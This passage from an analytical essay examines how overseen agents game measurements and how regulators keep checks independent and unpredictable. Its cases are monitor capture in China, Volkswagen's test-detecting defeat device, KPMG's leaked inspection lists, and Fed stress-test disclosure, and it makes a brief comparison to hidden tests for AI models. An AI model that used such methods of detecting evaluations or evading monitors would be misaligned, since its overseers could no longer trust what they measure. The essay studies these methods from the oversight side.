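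In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it selected by tender and paid itself. It gave each firm cities in several provinces so that none would grow too close to local officials. Much like the plants in the Gujarat experiment, cities neither chose nor paid their monitors. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, argue that the cities paid the firms through other contracts instead. Local environmental bureaus also buy equipment and services for stations outside the national network, and they began to buy more of these from the firm that ran their national stations. The chance that a city gave that firm such a contract in any quarter rose by about 17 percentage points relative to the other five firms. In 2015 the average chance for any city and firm in the sample had been 12.5%.

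After a city signed a contract, pollution readings at its national stations fell by 3.3 to 5%, while satellite estimates for the surrounding area did not change. The increase in contracts came mainly from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger and so still eligible for promotion. Cities with a contract also penalised plants within 15 kilometres of a station less often for air pollution, relative to plants 30 to 45 kilometres away.

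Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, doubts that this proves collusion. The satellite data have a resolution of about 10 kilometres, so if a polluter moves from two kilometres to eight kilometres from a station, the station will correctly record cleaner air while the satellite average stays the same. A city may also have ordinary reasons to hire a firm that already works there, and the local contracts are small compared with the central contract a firm would lose if caught cheating. Yang suggests searching the station records for direct signs of tampering, such as missing data or sudden drops at night.

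In Linfen in 2018, employees of one of the six operating firms helped officials tamper with the measurements. They blocked sampling inlets, aimed fans at them and switched equipment off at night, which lowered readings by 30 to 50%. The police detained 16 people, a court sent the former head of the environmental bureau to prison for two years, and the firm lost its qualification.

How often this happens is less certain. Fisman and colleagues calculate that collusion undid 65 to 130% of the reform's benefit in the cities concerned, but they compare a difference found only in the more polluted cities with another study's estimate of the effect of the earlier programme of real-time monitoring. Even if they are right about the collusion, the reform may have helped. Yang points out that a city could once tamper with its stations for free but now has to award a real contract.

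### An honest instrument that covers only part of the river

An agent can also game a reading without touching the instrument or corrupting anybody. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, shows this for water pollution. From 2003 the Chinese government used readings from several hundred river stations to help decide which local officials to promote. Rivers carry pollution downstream, so a station registers discharge only from factories upstream of it. An official who wanted a good reading had reason to be strict with those factories and could leave the ones downstream alone.

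He and colleagues compared factories just upstream of a station with factories just downstream, which should otherwise be similar. According to *Productivity in Polluting Industries*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), the upstream factories emitted 57% less pollution. They were also 24% less productive, mainly because they had spent more on equipment to reduce pollution. The difference in productivity appeared only after the government announced the new targets in 2003, and the stricter regulation reached only a few kilometres upstream. An earlier presentation of the work, *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), describes an internal order from December 2017 in which a city government told a list of polluting firms to shut down until the city's three stations met the national standard.

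The readings were true, and the water at the stations may well have become cleaner. We cannot tell from the comparison whether factories downstream polluted more than they would have without any monitors, or just as much. Promotion depended on a few kilometres of river, while the goal was presumably a clean river along its whole length. In the vector model, the measure puts a positive weight on cleaning up upstream and zero weight on cleaning up downstream. More accurate sensors in the same places would not reduce this distortion.

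To detect this in advance, an overseer can list the main ways the agent might harm the goal and check whether the instrument would register each one. If the gaps are too large, she can add instruments or take samples at random places. Satellites leave fewer gaps but record less detail, as Yang's objection to the air-pollution study illustrates. Gaps in time also matter. Local governments run many of the air monitors in the United States, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) found that a monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

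### Comparing self-reports with someone else's records

For some events, the agent is the only witness. When a nursing home resident falls at night, no inspector is there to see it. The US government publishes each home's rate of falls with major injury so that families can compare homes, but it calculates the rate from assessments the homes fill in themselves. A home that reports every fall therefore makes itself look worse.

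The inspector general of the US health department checked these assessments against hospital bills. For residents hospitalised after a fall, these were the claims that hospitals sent to Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers most older Americans. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) reports that the homes' assessments left out 43% of the serious falls in those claims. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), from an advocacy group for nursing-home residents, puts this at nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls between July 2022 and June 2023. Large homes, for-profit homes and homes that belonged to chains left out the most. The inspector general had already used hospital claims to check agencies that care for patients at home, and found that 55% of the major-injury falls in those claims were not accurately reported (HHS OIG, 2026).

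The comparison works because the hospital records the injury to get paid and usually has no reason to protect the home's rating. A hospital may still exaggerate an injury's severity if that brings a higher payment, and a company that owned both the hospital and the home might want to protect the home. But an overseer can use a record that somebody has reason to distort, as long as that person doesn't gain from the same distortion as the agent.

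Underreporting distorts comparisons between homes more than the average of 43% suggests because, as with the phone data in Kenya, some agents game more than others. A home that has ten serious falls and reports four will look safer than a home of the same size that has five and reports them all.

Hospital claims leave out falls that the home treated itself, and they can't show whether a home hid a fall or was careless with its paperwork. They could also become less reliable if the government fined homes for each fall in them, because a home would then have reason to keep an injured resident out of hospital. Fining homes for falls that appear in a hospital claim but not in the home's own assessment would be safer, because a home could avoid the fine by reporting the fall. A home might still try to hide a fall from both records to protect its published rating, so inspectors would need to look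 for untreated injuries.

### Conditions for independence

The agent should not choose who measures it. Making agents change auditors every few years is a poor substitute. Under Gujarat's three-year limit, an auditor who had to leave one plant could still use his reputation for leniency to win work at another. Random assignment removes this motive to be lenient, but it costs more where auditors need a long time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, for example, might keep an assigned client for several years.

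Agents can fund the measurement as long as they can't decide who receives the money or withhold it after a bad result. A levy on all plants would meet this condition. The fee has to cover the cost of measuring, and the condition has to apply to every other payment between the agents and those who measure them. For example, the Chinese government could have barred the six firms from selling anything to the cities they monitored. Fisman and colleagues speculate that such a ban would have discouraged firms from bidding, in which case the government would have had to pay them more.

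The overseer should receive the original readings directly, with their times and places and a record of any that are missing, because a monthly average from the operator would hide suspicious patterns. If Gujarat's auditors had reported only whether each plant complied, nobody could have seen that most dust readings lay just below the limit. Detailed records were also needed to discover that the Jersey City monitor took fewer samples on alert days, and Yang's proposed tests for the Chinese stations require them too.

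Finally, someone else should repeat a random share of the measurements before the true values change much. This person must be independent too, which seems to require another checker, but an overseer can put better safeguards on a small number of repeat measurements than on all the originals. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings held certificates for a different class of plant, so they could not compete for the business of the plants they visited.

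The call-centre overseer could meet these conditions by charging every branch the same levy and using the money to pay survey firms that she assigns at random. She would collect each customer's answers directly and have a second firm repeat one interview in five. She also needs to take the list of callers from the telephone system herself. If the branch supplies the list, it can leave out the callers it cut off, and even an honest survey firm will then report that nearly every caller's problem was solved.

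## Keeping checks unpredictable while the rules stay public

Honest survey firms can still mislead the overseer if the call centre's branches know which calls the firms will ask about. Suppose the firms always contact people who rang on the first Monday of the month. A branch can solve every problem that day, hang up on callers for the rest of the month, and still get a survey result of 100% of problems solved. Keeping the day secret would stop this. But if the overseer also kept her 70% threshold secret, she would be fining branches under a rule they could not know.

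### What an overseer can fairly hide

She can hide the standard, here the 70% threshold. She can hide the test items, such as the interviewers' exact questions or the imaginary recession a bank has to survive. Or she can hide when and where the check takes place.

Courts object to hidden standards. In 1995 a US appeals court cancelled a $25,000 fine that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had imposed on General Electric over its handling of toxic waste. The judges accepted the agency's reading of its own regulations, but they found that the company had lacked fair notice because it could not have worked out that reading in advance. Hidden standards also weaken deterrence, because a branch that solves 65% of its calls can't tell whether it needs to improve. And an overseer who never announced a threshold can choose one after seeing the results, and so spare her friends.

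The overseer can reasonably hide a detail if an agent who always follows the published rules would pass whatever the detail turns out to be. The time and place of a check easily meet this condition. A branch that solves well over 70% of its problems every day will pass whichever day she checks. Test items also meet it if she draws them from a field she has described. Learner drivers know the traffic rules but not the route the examiner will choose, and this is generally accepted as fair. But if the overseer had promised to ask whether the problem was gone and then fined branches for their hold music, she would be enforcing a new standard that she had not published.

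An agent she fines must also be able to dispute the result, so she has to reveal the items afterwards. She therefore needs a steady supply of new ones.

### Air quality on days without measurements

Some American air monitors collect fine particles on a filter that a technician has to change, and the EPA lets many of them run only every sixth day, on a calendar it publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare the air around these monitors on the days they ran with the air on other days.

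Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. A six-day cycle moves through the week, so differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap. Zou also found no gap where monitors ran daily. The gap was larger in periods of high pollution, when an area was more likely to break the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The average effect is small, but a city slightly above the limit may need only a small drop on monitored days to meet it.

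The EPA could use the same number of filters on random days and keep the dates secret. Edward Lazear showed in a 2006 paper on speeding drivers and school tests that whether secrecy works better than an announcement depends on the fine. Suppose the overseer can check the call centre on 20 days out of 100, and an employee who cuts everybody off earns €109 a day more than one who stays just within the 70% rule. If the fine for a bad day is €600 and the days are secret, the expected fine is €120 every day, so cutting callers off never pays. If the fine is only €500, the expected fine is €100, and secret checks deter nobody who cares only about money. The overseer would then do better to announce the 20 days, because staff would be certain to be fined €500 for cutting callers off on those days, which would deter them at least then.

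### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Hiding the date of a check is useless if the agent can recognise the check when it happens. For decades, regulators measured exhaust by putting a car on rollers in a laboratory and driving it through a published sequence of speeds, during which the drive wheels turned but the steering wheel hardly moved. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, Volkswagen's software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. The software ran the full emission controls during tests and weakened them on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

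Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with instruments carried in the car. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid them to test three diesel cars on ordinary American roads, and they published the results in May 2014. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed near or below the limit on most routes, so diesel technology could not be the whole explanation.

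Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that changed little. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software behind the deception, known as a defeat device. The EPA then told all manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, but refused to say what they would be. The emission limit and the ban on defeat devices had been public all along, so a manufacturer that obeyed both did not need to know the driving patterns in advance.

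### European road tests and fuel meters

In 2014 the ICCT found that modern European diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. From September 2017, new models in the EU had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. The rules specify the mix of town, country and motorway driving and the permitted range of temperatures and altitudes, but traffic and the driver determine the exact sequence of speeds. At first a diesel car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre in the road test. The allowance fell to 1.43 times in 2020 and to 1.1 times for new models from September 2023.

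As a result, a car that is clean only on rollers can no longer get approval, but a manufacturer can still design for the permitted conditions. The update that Volkswagen installed in European cars after the scandal kept the exhaust treatment fully effective only between 15 and 33°C. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that such a temperature window can itself be an illegal defeat device, since much of Europe is colder than 15°C for much of the year.

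For fuel consumption, and therefore carbon dioxide, the EU went further and has required new cars to record their actual fuel use since 2021. The meter runs on every trip, so there is no separate test for the car to recognise. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory, and diesels 18.1% more. Plug-in hybrids, which have a battery to charge and a fuel engine, emitted about 3.5 times their official figure. For plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, the campaign group Transport & Environment used the same official data to calculate that emissions were 4.9 times the official figure.

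Most of the gap for hybrids comes from the official formula's assumption about electric driving. Transport & Environment found that the formula assumed 84% of the distance was electric, while the real share was 27%. This required no cheating software, and manufacturers gained from selling hybrids whether or not owners charged them. The EU has since made the assumption less generous for new models in two steps, from 2025 and 2027, but its fines still depend on official figures. Under the 2019 regulation, a manufacturer pays €95 per car for every gram by which its fleet's official emissions exceed the target, and the Commission has only to study whether road data should adjust the figures from 2030. So far, the meters have improved the EU's knowledge of carbon dioxide emissions more than its enforcement.

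### How KPMG got the inspection list

Secrecy also depends on the people who keep the secret. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, inspects a sample of each large firm's audits every year and keeps the selection confidential until shortly before the inspection. In 2014, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits they examined.

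In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, an inspection official at the PCAOB, who brought confidential files with him, including a list of KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, passed later lists to a former colleague who had already moved there. An auditor has 45 days after signing its report to complete the file. In 2016 KPMG staff used this period to go back over listed audits and improve the paperwork, although the firm had already given its opinion on the accounts. In early 2017 a partner who had learned of a coming inspection reported the leak inside the firm, and KPMG informed the regulators.

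In June 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, fined KPMG $50 million. The penalty also covered cheating in the firm's internal training exams. Staff had shared answers, and some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark and passed with fewer than 25% of answers correct.

The sanctioning criterion was sound, and the inspectors may have examined the files honestly. But because of the leak, they saw KPMG's best work instead of a sample of its usual work. The leak also distorted comparisons between firms, because only KPMG had the list. An overseer who relies on a leaked secret is worse off than one who has no secret. If the PCAOB had published the list, every firm would have prepared, but the board would at least have known to discount the results.

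The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know which audits are planned. If each of 50 employees with access to the list has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret that year is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). With five employees, it is 95%. To reduce the risk, the overseer can draw the sample as late as possible and give each inspector only his own part of it. She can also check for leaks by comparing the results of audits on the list with those of a few she adds at the last moment. Developers of hidden tests for AI models face the same risk with their staff and contractors.

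### When uncertainty improves behaviour and what it costs

An overseer can also hide how much each measurement will count, so that agents don't concentrate on whichever counts most. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would choose. In 2004, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recommended more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals for the same reason. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when hiding the weights helps.

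In their model an agent has two tasks and finds one of them easier, but only he knows which. If it is the first, his efforts e1 and e2 cost him

½(e1 + λe2)²,

where λ is at least 1 and measures how much harder he finds the second task. The principal wants a balance of both. If she publishes equal rates of pay for the two tasks, he does only the easy one. She could pay more for the hard one, but she doesn't know which it is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve this. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of public contracts with fixed rates can get both types of agent to work at both tasks, because at least one type will prefer the contract meant for the other, which pays more for the task he finds easy.

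Suppose she instead commits to tossing a coin after he has done the work. Heads pays him β for each unit of the first task and nothing for the second, and tails does the reverse. A risk-averse agent will insure himself by doing some of both. If his aversion to risk is r and he finds the first task easier, his best efforts satisfy

e1 − e2 = ln λ / (rβ)  and  e1 + λe2 = β / (1 + λ),

as long as neither effort reaches zero. With λ = 1.25, β = 3 and r = 1, he chooses about 0.63 and 0.56. Under a public scheme that pays 1.5 for each task, which is the same on average, he would choose 1.5 and 0. If call-centre staff have to solve problems and also record faults for the engineers, the coin gets the faults recorded.

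The coin toss exposes the agent to more risk. Under the public scheme, his pay depends on two measurements whose errors partly cancel, while after the coin toss it depends on one measurement with twice the weight. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of pay from this source is 4.5σ² under the public scheme and 9σ² under the coin toss, and the principal has to pay the agent more to accept it. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the variance is 9σ² under both schemes and no extra pay is needed. Ederer and colleagues find that opacity is better for the principal when measurements are precise or their errors move together, provided that she cares enough about balance. It is also better when the agent has only a slight preference between tasks. It is worse if she already knows his preferences, if she doesn't much need balance, or if he is not risk-averse enough.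 In the numerical example, an agent with risk aversion r below about 0.06 ignores the coin and does only the easy task.

So hidden weights may do little against a large company whose shareholders spread their risks. A secret inspection date doesn't have this weakness, because the €600 fine in the call centre deters even staff who are indifferent to risk. The comparison also covers only contracts that are linear after the coin toss. A complicated public contract could in principle do better, but agents might not understand it.

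Agents in this model know the odds. In practice they often have to guess a hidden rule from earlier ones, as university applicants do from last year's cutoff scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, show that hiding a pass-fail rule from such agents can greatly increase the decision-maker's errors. One reason is that agents who rely on past rules can keep responding to a bad rule after the decision-maker has corrected it. If they give each rule γ times the weight of the one that followed it, this delay can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9.

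Publishing the rules also reduces confusion. An agent who can see that he will fail whatever he does has no reason to change, so the decision-maker observes his true characteristics. An agent who has to guess the rules may guess wrongly, change his characteristics and fail anyway. If k types of agent could have ended up looking like him, the decision-maker can't tell which type he was, and she can make up to k times as many mistakes.

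These are worst cases, and they assume a decision-maker who never randomises. In the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosure made the standard rules 23% less accurate. An overseer therefore can't assume that either secrecy or openness will give her fewer errors. But if her rule changes little from year to year, agents will soon infer most of it, and secrecy will mainly hurt newcomers.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

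Every year the Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest American banks, runs their data through its own models to estimate how much capital each would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio during that recession plus a year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

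Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a capital ratio of 12%. In the test the ratio falls by 3 percentage points to 9%, and planned dividends come to 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, so the buffer is 3.5%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5%, the bank needs $80 billion of capital. If the Fed revises a model and the ratio falls to 8% in the test instead, the bank needs $90 billion, although neither the bank nor the published formula has changed.

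Before the reforms, the Fed published each year's scenario ahead of the test and a general account of its models, but not the full equations. On 23 December 2024 it announced that it would seek public comment on major changes to the test. That month the Bank Policy Institute and four other business groups challenged the existing framework in a federal court in Ohio (*Complaint*, 2024). According to *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve*, a page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the plaintiffs, they argued that a "black-box" test violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The court paused the case in May 2025 while the Fed drafted new rules.

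In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish nearly everything. *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Fed staff memo, sets out the plan. The last row of the table comes from a separate proposal the Fed made that April.

| | Before the reforms | Proposals of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General description and key variables | Equations, variables and coefficients, with public comment on material changes |
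| Scenario | Final version before the test | Draft for comment around 15 October, final version by 15 February |
| Date of the balance sheet | 31 December | 30 September |
| Result that sets the buffer | Latest test | Average of the latest two tests |

A change to a model would count as material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average. The balance-sheet date falls before the draft scenario appears, so a bank could not rearrange its loans to suit the recession in that scenario. It could still arrange them to suit the models, which would stay public all year.

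### The case for publishing the models

The banks' best argument is fair notice. A bank can follow every published rule and still not know how much capital it needs, because models it can't see determine the amount. By the condition for fair secrecy given earlier, the hidden models are part of the standard. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a 2025 speech by the Fed governor Michael Barr, compares full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. That comparison would fit a test that only checked whether banks met a known requirement, but the stress test also sets each bank's requirement.

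Disclosure has practical advantages too. Aiken and colleagues expect that it would help banks plan their capital and lending, and that academics and analysts would find mistakes in the models. Miran (2025), another governor, adds in a supporting statement, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, that openness increases trust in the regulator. Large banks complained that an unpredictable test made them pay out less to shareholders and hold more capital than they otherwise would, which is another form of the risk cost from the theory of opacity. A supervisor who wants safe banks would welcome some of that caution, but she could get it more openly by raising the capital requirement.

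### The case for keeping them secret

Barr's best argument is that banks will move into assets whose losses the models underestimate. Suppose a bank expects to lose 6% on each of two kinds of loan in a severe recession, but the Fed's model projects 6% for the first and only 3% for the second. By moving $100 billion from the first to the second, the bank cuts its projected losses by $3 billion without becoming any safer. If many banks do the same, they will all be exposed to the same error. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, says that the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate how much this would lower capital.

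He gives an example from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices.

The example only partly supports Barr's argument. The banks did this without the Fed's full equations, so secrecy had not prevented gaming, and supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges. But the banks exploited the general shape of the scenario, which they could predict, and that supports Barr's view that they will also exploit the models once they can read them.

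A public model may also become harder to change. Before 2008, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used a stress test whose details it had published as a formal rule. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in a 2015 paper that the regulator had never updated the model's key parameters while the mortgage market changed. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government had to take them over. Barr cites this precedent and expects the comment process to be lopsided, because banks will object to models that overstate their losses but not to those that understate them.

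Barr says the process had begun to weaken the test before any comments arrived. The proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. Fed staff expected no material change in total requirements, because a new revenue model would offset most of that increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the revenue model would use the banking industry's estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

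### What the Fed decided

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that had been through public comment (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the freeze an instance of the stagnation he had predicted. The stress test still took place in June, but it did not affect capital requirements. All 32 banks stayed above their minimums (Federal Reserve, 2026), and their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points.

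The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the dissenting vote. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, describes the rules as largely the same as the proposals. The Fed will invite comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of the last two tests.

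The Fed expects the changes together to cut the yearly variation in requirements by about half. Averaging alone would do this if results varied independently from year to year, since the change in a two-year average is half the difference between two single-year results. Averaging requires no disclosure, so the Fed could have relieved banks of much of the risk that opacity imposes while keeping its equations secret. But it would have reacted more slowly when a bank became riskier, and averaging would not have answered the complaint about fair notice.

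In a September 2025 speech, Barr proposed setting capital buffers by published regulation, at a higher level where necessary, and keeping the stress test as a secret and flexible way to find weaknesses. Banks would know what they had to hold, and the Fed could change its scenarios whenever it liked. The drawbacks are that requirements would fit each bank less closely and a bad result would no longer automatically raise a bank's requirement, though Barr would let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases. A Bank Policy Institute official told Banking Dive that the plan would "abandon" the move towards transparency and was poor policy.

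The Fed could also have published its models and a range of scenarios, then drawn one scenario at random after the balance-sheet date. Banks would still have fair notice, because one with enough capital for every scenario in the range would be sure of passing. A bank could still exploit errors in the models, but it could not tailor its balance sheet to the details of a single recession. The two market shocks are a small step in this direction, although the Fed will take comments on the scenarios before it uses them.

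Researchers will be able to check Barr's main prediction after the 2027 test, the first to use models that have been through public comment. If he is right, banks will have moved towards the assets for which the published models project smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

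## Making the sanction follow the independent measurement

A bad result in the Federal Reserve's stress test raises a bank's capital requirement by formula. In most other fields, one person takes the measurement and others decide later what to do about it. If those decisions depend on something other than the measurement, the agent has no reason to change, even when the measurement is taken honestly and the agent cannot predict it.

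### From the reading to the penalty

The steps can take a long time. In *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) trace one case through the files of Gujarat's pollution board. An inspector visited a plant in September 2008, and four months later the board ordered it to close. The plant installed equipment to reduce its pollution, but the board ordered it to close again after two more inspections. The plant then changed its production process, and the board withdrew the order in June 2009, more than nine months after the first visit.

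In the call centre, the count of closed calls or a branch's friends could get back in at any step.

| Step | Under the call-back rule | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A survey firm rings customers | The branch influences the firm or the list of callers |
| Finding | An analyst works out the share solved | The analyst counts customers who didn't answer as satisfied |
| Decision | The overseer compares the share with 70% | A director excuses a branch because it closes the most calls |
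| Sanction | The finance department deducts the fine | The department raises the branch's budget by the same amount |
| Appeal | A panel hears the branch's objections | The panel accepts the branch's own call log as evidence |

Kir's enforcement collapse can therefore happen at any step after the measurement. Two attendance programmes in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, India, differed in who controlled those steps.

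### Photographs that set teachers' pay

Banerjee and Duflo put absence rates in Indian public services at over 24% for teachers and over 40% for health workers. Seva Mandir, a charity, ran about 150 village schools in Udaipur with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent. During unannounced visits in August 2003, 44% of the teachers were absent.

The next month Seva Mandir gave cameras to the teachers of 57 randomly chosen schools, which *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) compared with 56 other schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time. A day was valid if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers earned 500 rupees a month for ten or fewer valid days and 50 rupees for each further day. Twenty days earned 1,000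 rupees, the fixed salary in the comparison schools. The charity could in principle dismiss teachers in the comparison schools for absence, but it dismissed none of them during the study.

Over 30 months, 21% of teachers were absent in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools. Teachers with cameras did not make up for the extra days by teaching less when they came, and after a year their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. Four years after the start, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the comparison schools, so about half the original difference remained.

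The cameras would probably have changed little without the bonus. A teacher who has missed most of a month can no longer reach the eleventh day of attendance, so he earns nothing by attending until the next month, although the camera still records him. Teachers in this position became more likely to attend as soon as a new month started, while those already earning 50 rupees a day showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues also fitted a model to the camera schools. With the bonus set to zero, it predicted about the same absence as in the comparison schools.

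The researchers' monthly visits had no consequences for teachers, so they can serve as an audit. On 1,337 days with both a visit and camera data, the two agreed 80% of the time. On 13% of these days, the visitor found the school open but the photographs did not earn the teacher a valid day, often because they were less than five hours apart. On 7%, the school was closed although the photographs were valid, mostly because the teacher had left in the middle of the day and come back. The rule thus denied credit to teachers who had come for at least part of the day about twice as often as it gave credit for a day when the visitor found the school closed. Teachers accepted the principle of the programme, but many resented losing a whole day's credit when they had worked four hours and 55 minutes.

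### Time stamps that officials could overrule

Seva Mandir then agreed with the government to monitor nurses at small rural health posts in the same district. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, by Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, describes the result. Three times a day, each monitored nurse had to sign a register on the wall and stamp it with a password-protected machine that printed the time. The charity monitored regular nurses on Mondays at 33 posts with a single nurse. At 16 posts with two nurses, it monitored the second nurse, who had a yearly contract, on three days a week. Another 39 single-nurse posts and 12 two-nurse posts served for comparison.

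In February 2006 the district's chief medical officer announced the penalties. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and a second such month would lead to suspension. The charity could not impose these penalties itself. It sent its records to the health administration, and the local health centres that supervised the nurses were supposed to make the deductions. The centres also decided which absences to excuse, such as those for official meetings or vaccination work, and excused days counted as days present.

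| Nurse present on Mondays, posts with one nurse | Monitored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| July 2007, approximately | 25% | 35% |

The size of the early difference is uncertain because its standard error is about 15 percentage points and visits to the comparison posts began only in September 2006. The contract nurses improved later on average, but by July 2007 their advantage had disappeared too.

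In the stamp records for February 2006, excuses covered about 17% of the contract nurses' monitored days and broken machines another 3%. Over the following months the nurses came less often, but their recorded absences did not increase, because more days were recorded as excused or as machine failures. Few nurses lost any pay in the later months.

Suppose the charity monitors a nurse on 12 days in a month. She comes to work on three, has an excuse for five and misses four without one. She was present on only a quarter of the monitored days, but excused days don't count as absences, so her official absence rate is 4/12, or 33%, and she keeps her full pay.

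Nurses could also create an exemption by breaking their machines. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until somebody replaced it, and nobody could replace it while she was away from her post. Some machines looked as if someone had thrown them against a wall. Excused days, however, required the supervisors' cooperation. Banerjee and colleagues found that reports of fieldwork had become more frequent, although official meetings had not, and nobody could check whether the nurses had done the fieldwork. The health centres refused to share their lists of excused days.

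Banerjee and colleagues trace this to the officials' position. The district head wanted incentives, so his subordinates could hardly refuse to introduce them, but the subordinates also faced the nurses' complaints. Openly cancelling a rule that asked nurses to come only half the time would have been embarrassing, and granting excuses was easier. Because everyone had followed the rules on paper, the district head had no grounds for disciplining anybody.

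### What else differed between the two programmes

J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research centre behind both studies, concludes that incentives quickly fail if supervisors have "any discretion" over applying them. The contrast between teachers and nurses can't support such a general claim, because much more than discretion differed:

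- Seva Mandir employed the teachers, measured their attendance and paid them. For the nurses it only did the measuring.
- The teachers had little political influence and could not easily resist new rules, while many of the nurses were permanent government employees.
- The teachers could gain from the new scheme as well as lose, and each day changed their pay by a small amount. The nurses faced only penalties, and the second one was severe.
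- A teacher's work was all at the school. Nurses had real duties elsewhere, so their scheme needed some way to excuse them.

The timing within the nurses' programme is better evidence. With the same nurses, posts and announced penalties, the programme made a large difference to attendance at first and none later, while excuses multiplied. The contract nurses, who had no permanent jobs, eventually had the same outcome as the regular ones, which strengthens the evidence. Still, the excuses may have been a symptom of an administration with no interest in attendance, which could have spared the nurses in another way, such as by failing to process the deductions.

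Doctors and other staff at larger Indian health centres faced a similar scheme, which the slides *Deal with the Devil (2014)* describe as the government's own idea. Supervisors there expected doctors to be present only half the time and ignored attendance when ranking staff. The slides call the scheme's implementation problematic and unsustainable, so government sponsorship is evidently not enough to make such a scheme work.

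Reliably penalizing absence helps little when attendance itself does little for the goal. Even while the penalties worked, patients benefited little. On average, fewer than one patient was at an open post at any given time, and better attendance did not clearly raise that number. People had largely abandoned the service, and more days with a nurse at her post did not bring them back, whereas more days of teaching did improve pupils' test scores.

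### Why random inspections found less

An experiment with Gujarat's pollution board, the same board as in the auditor experiment, gives a reason not to remove officials' discretion everywhere, even if it ruined the nurses' programme. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment, which covered 960 plants. In the year before, the average plant had received about 1.2 inspections, and around 40% of plants had received fewer than the rules prescribed. The board doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants and chose the extra visits at random.

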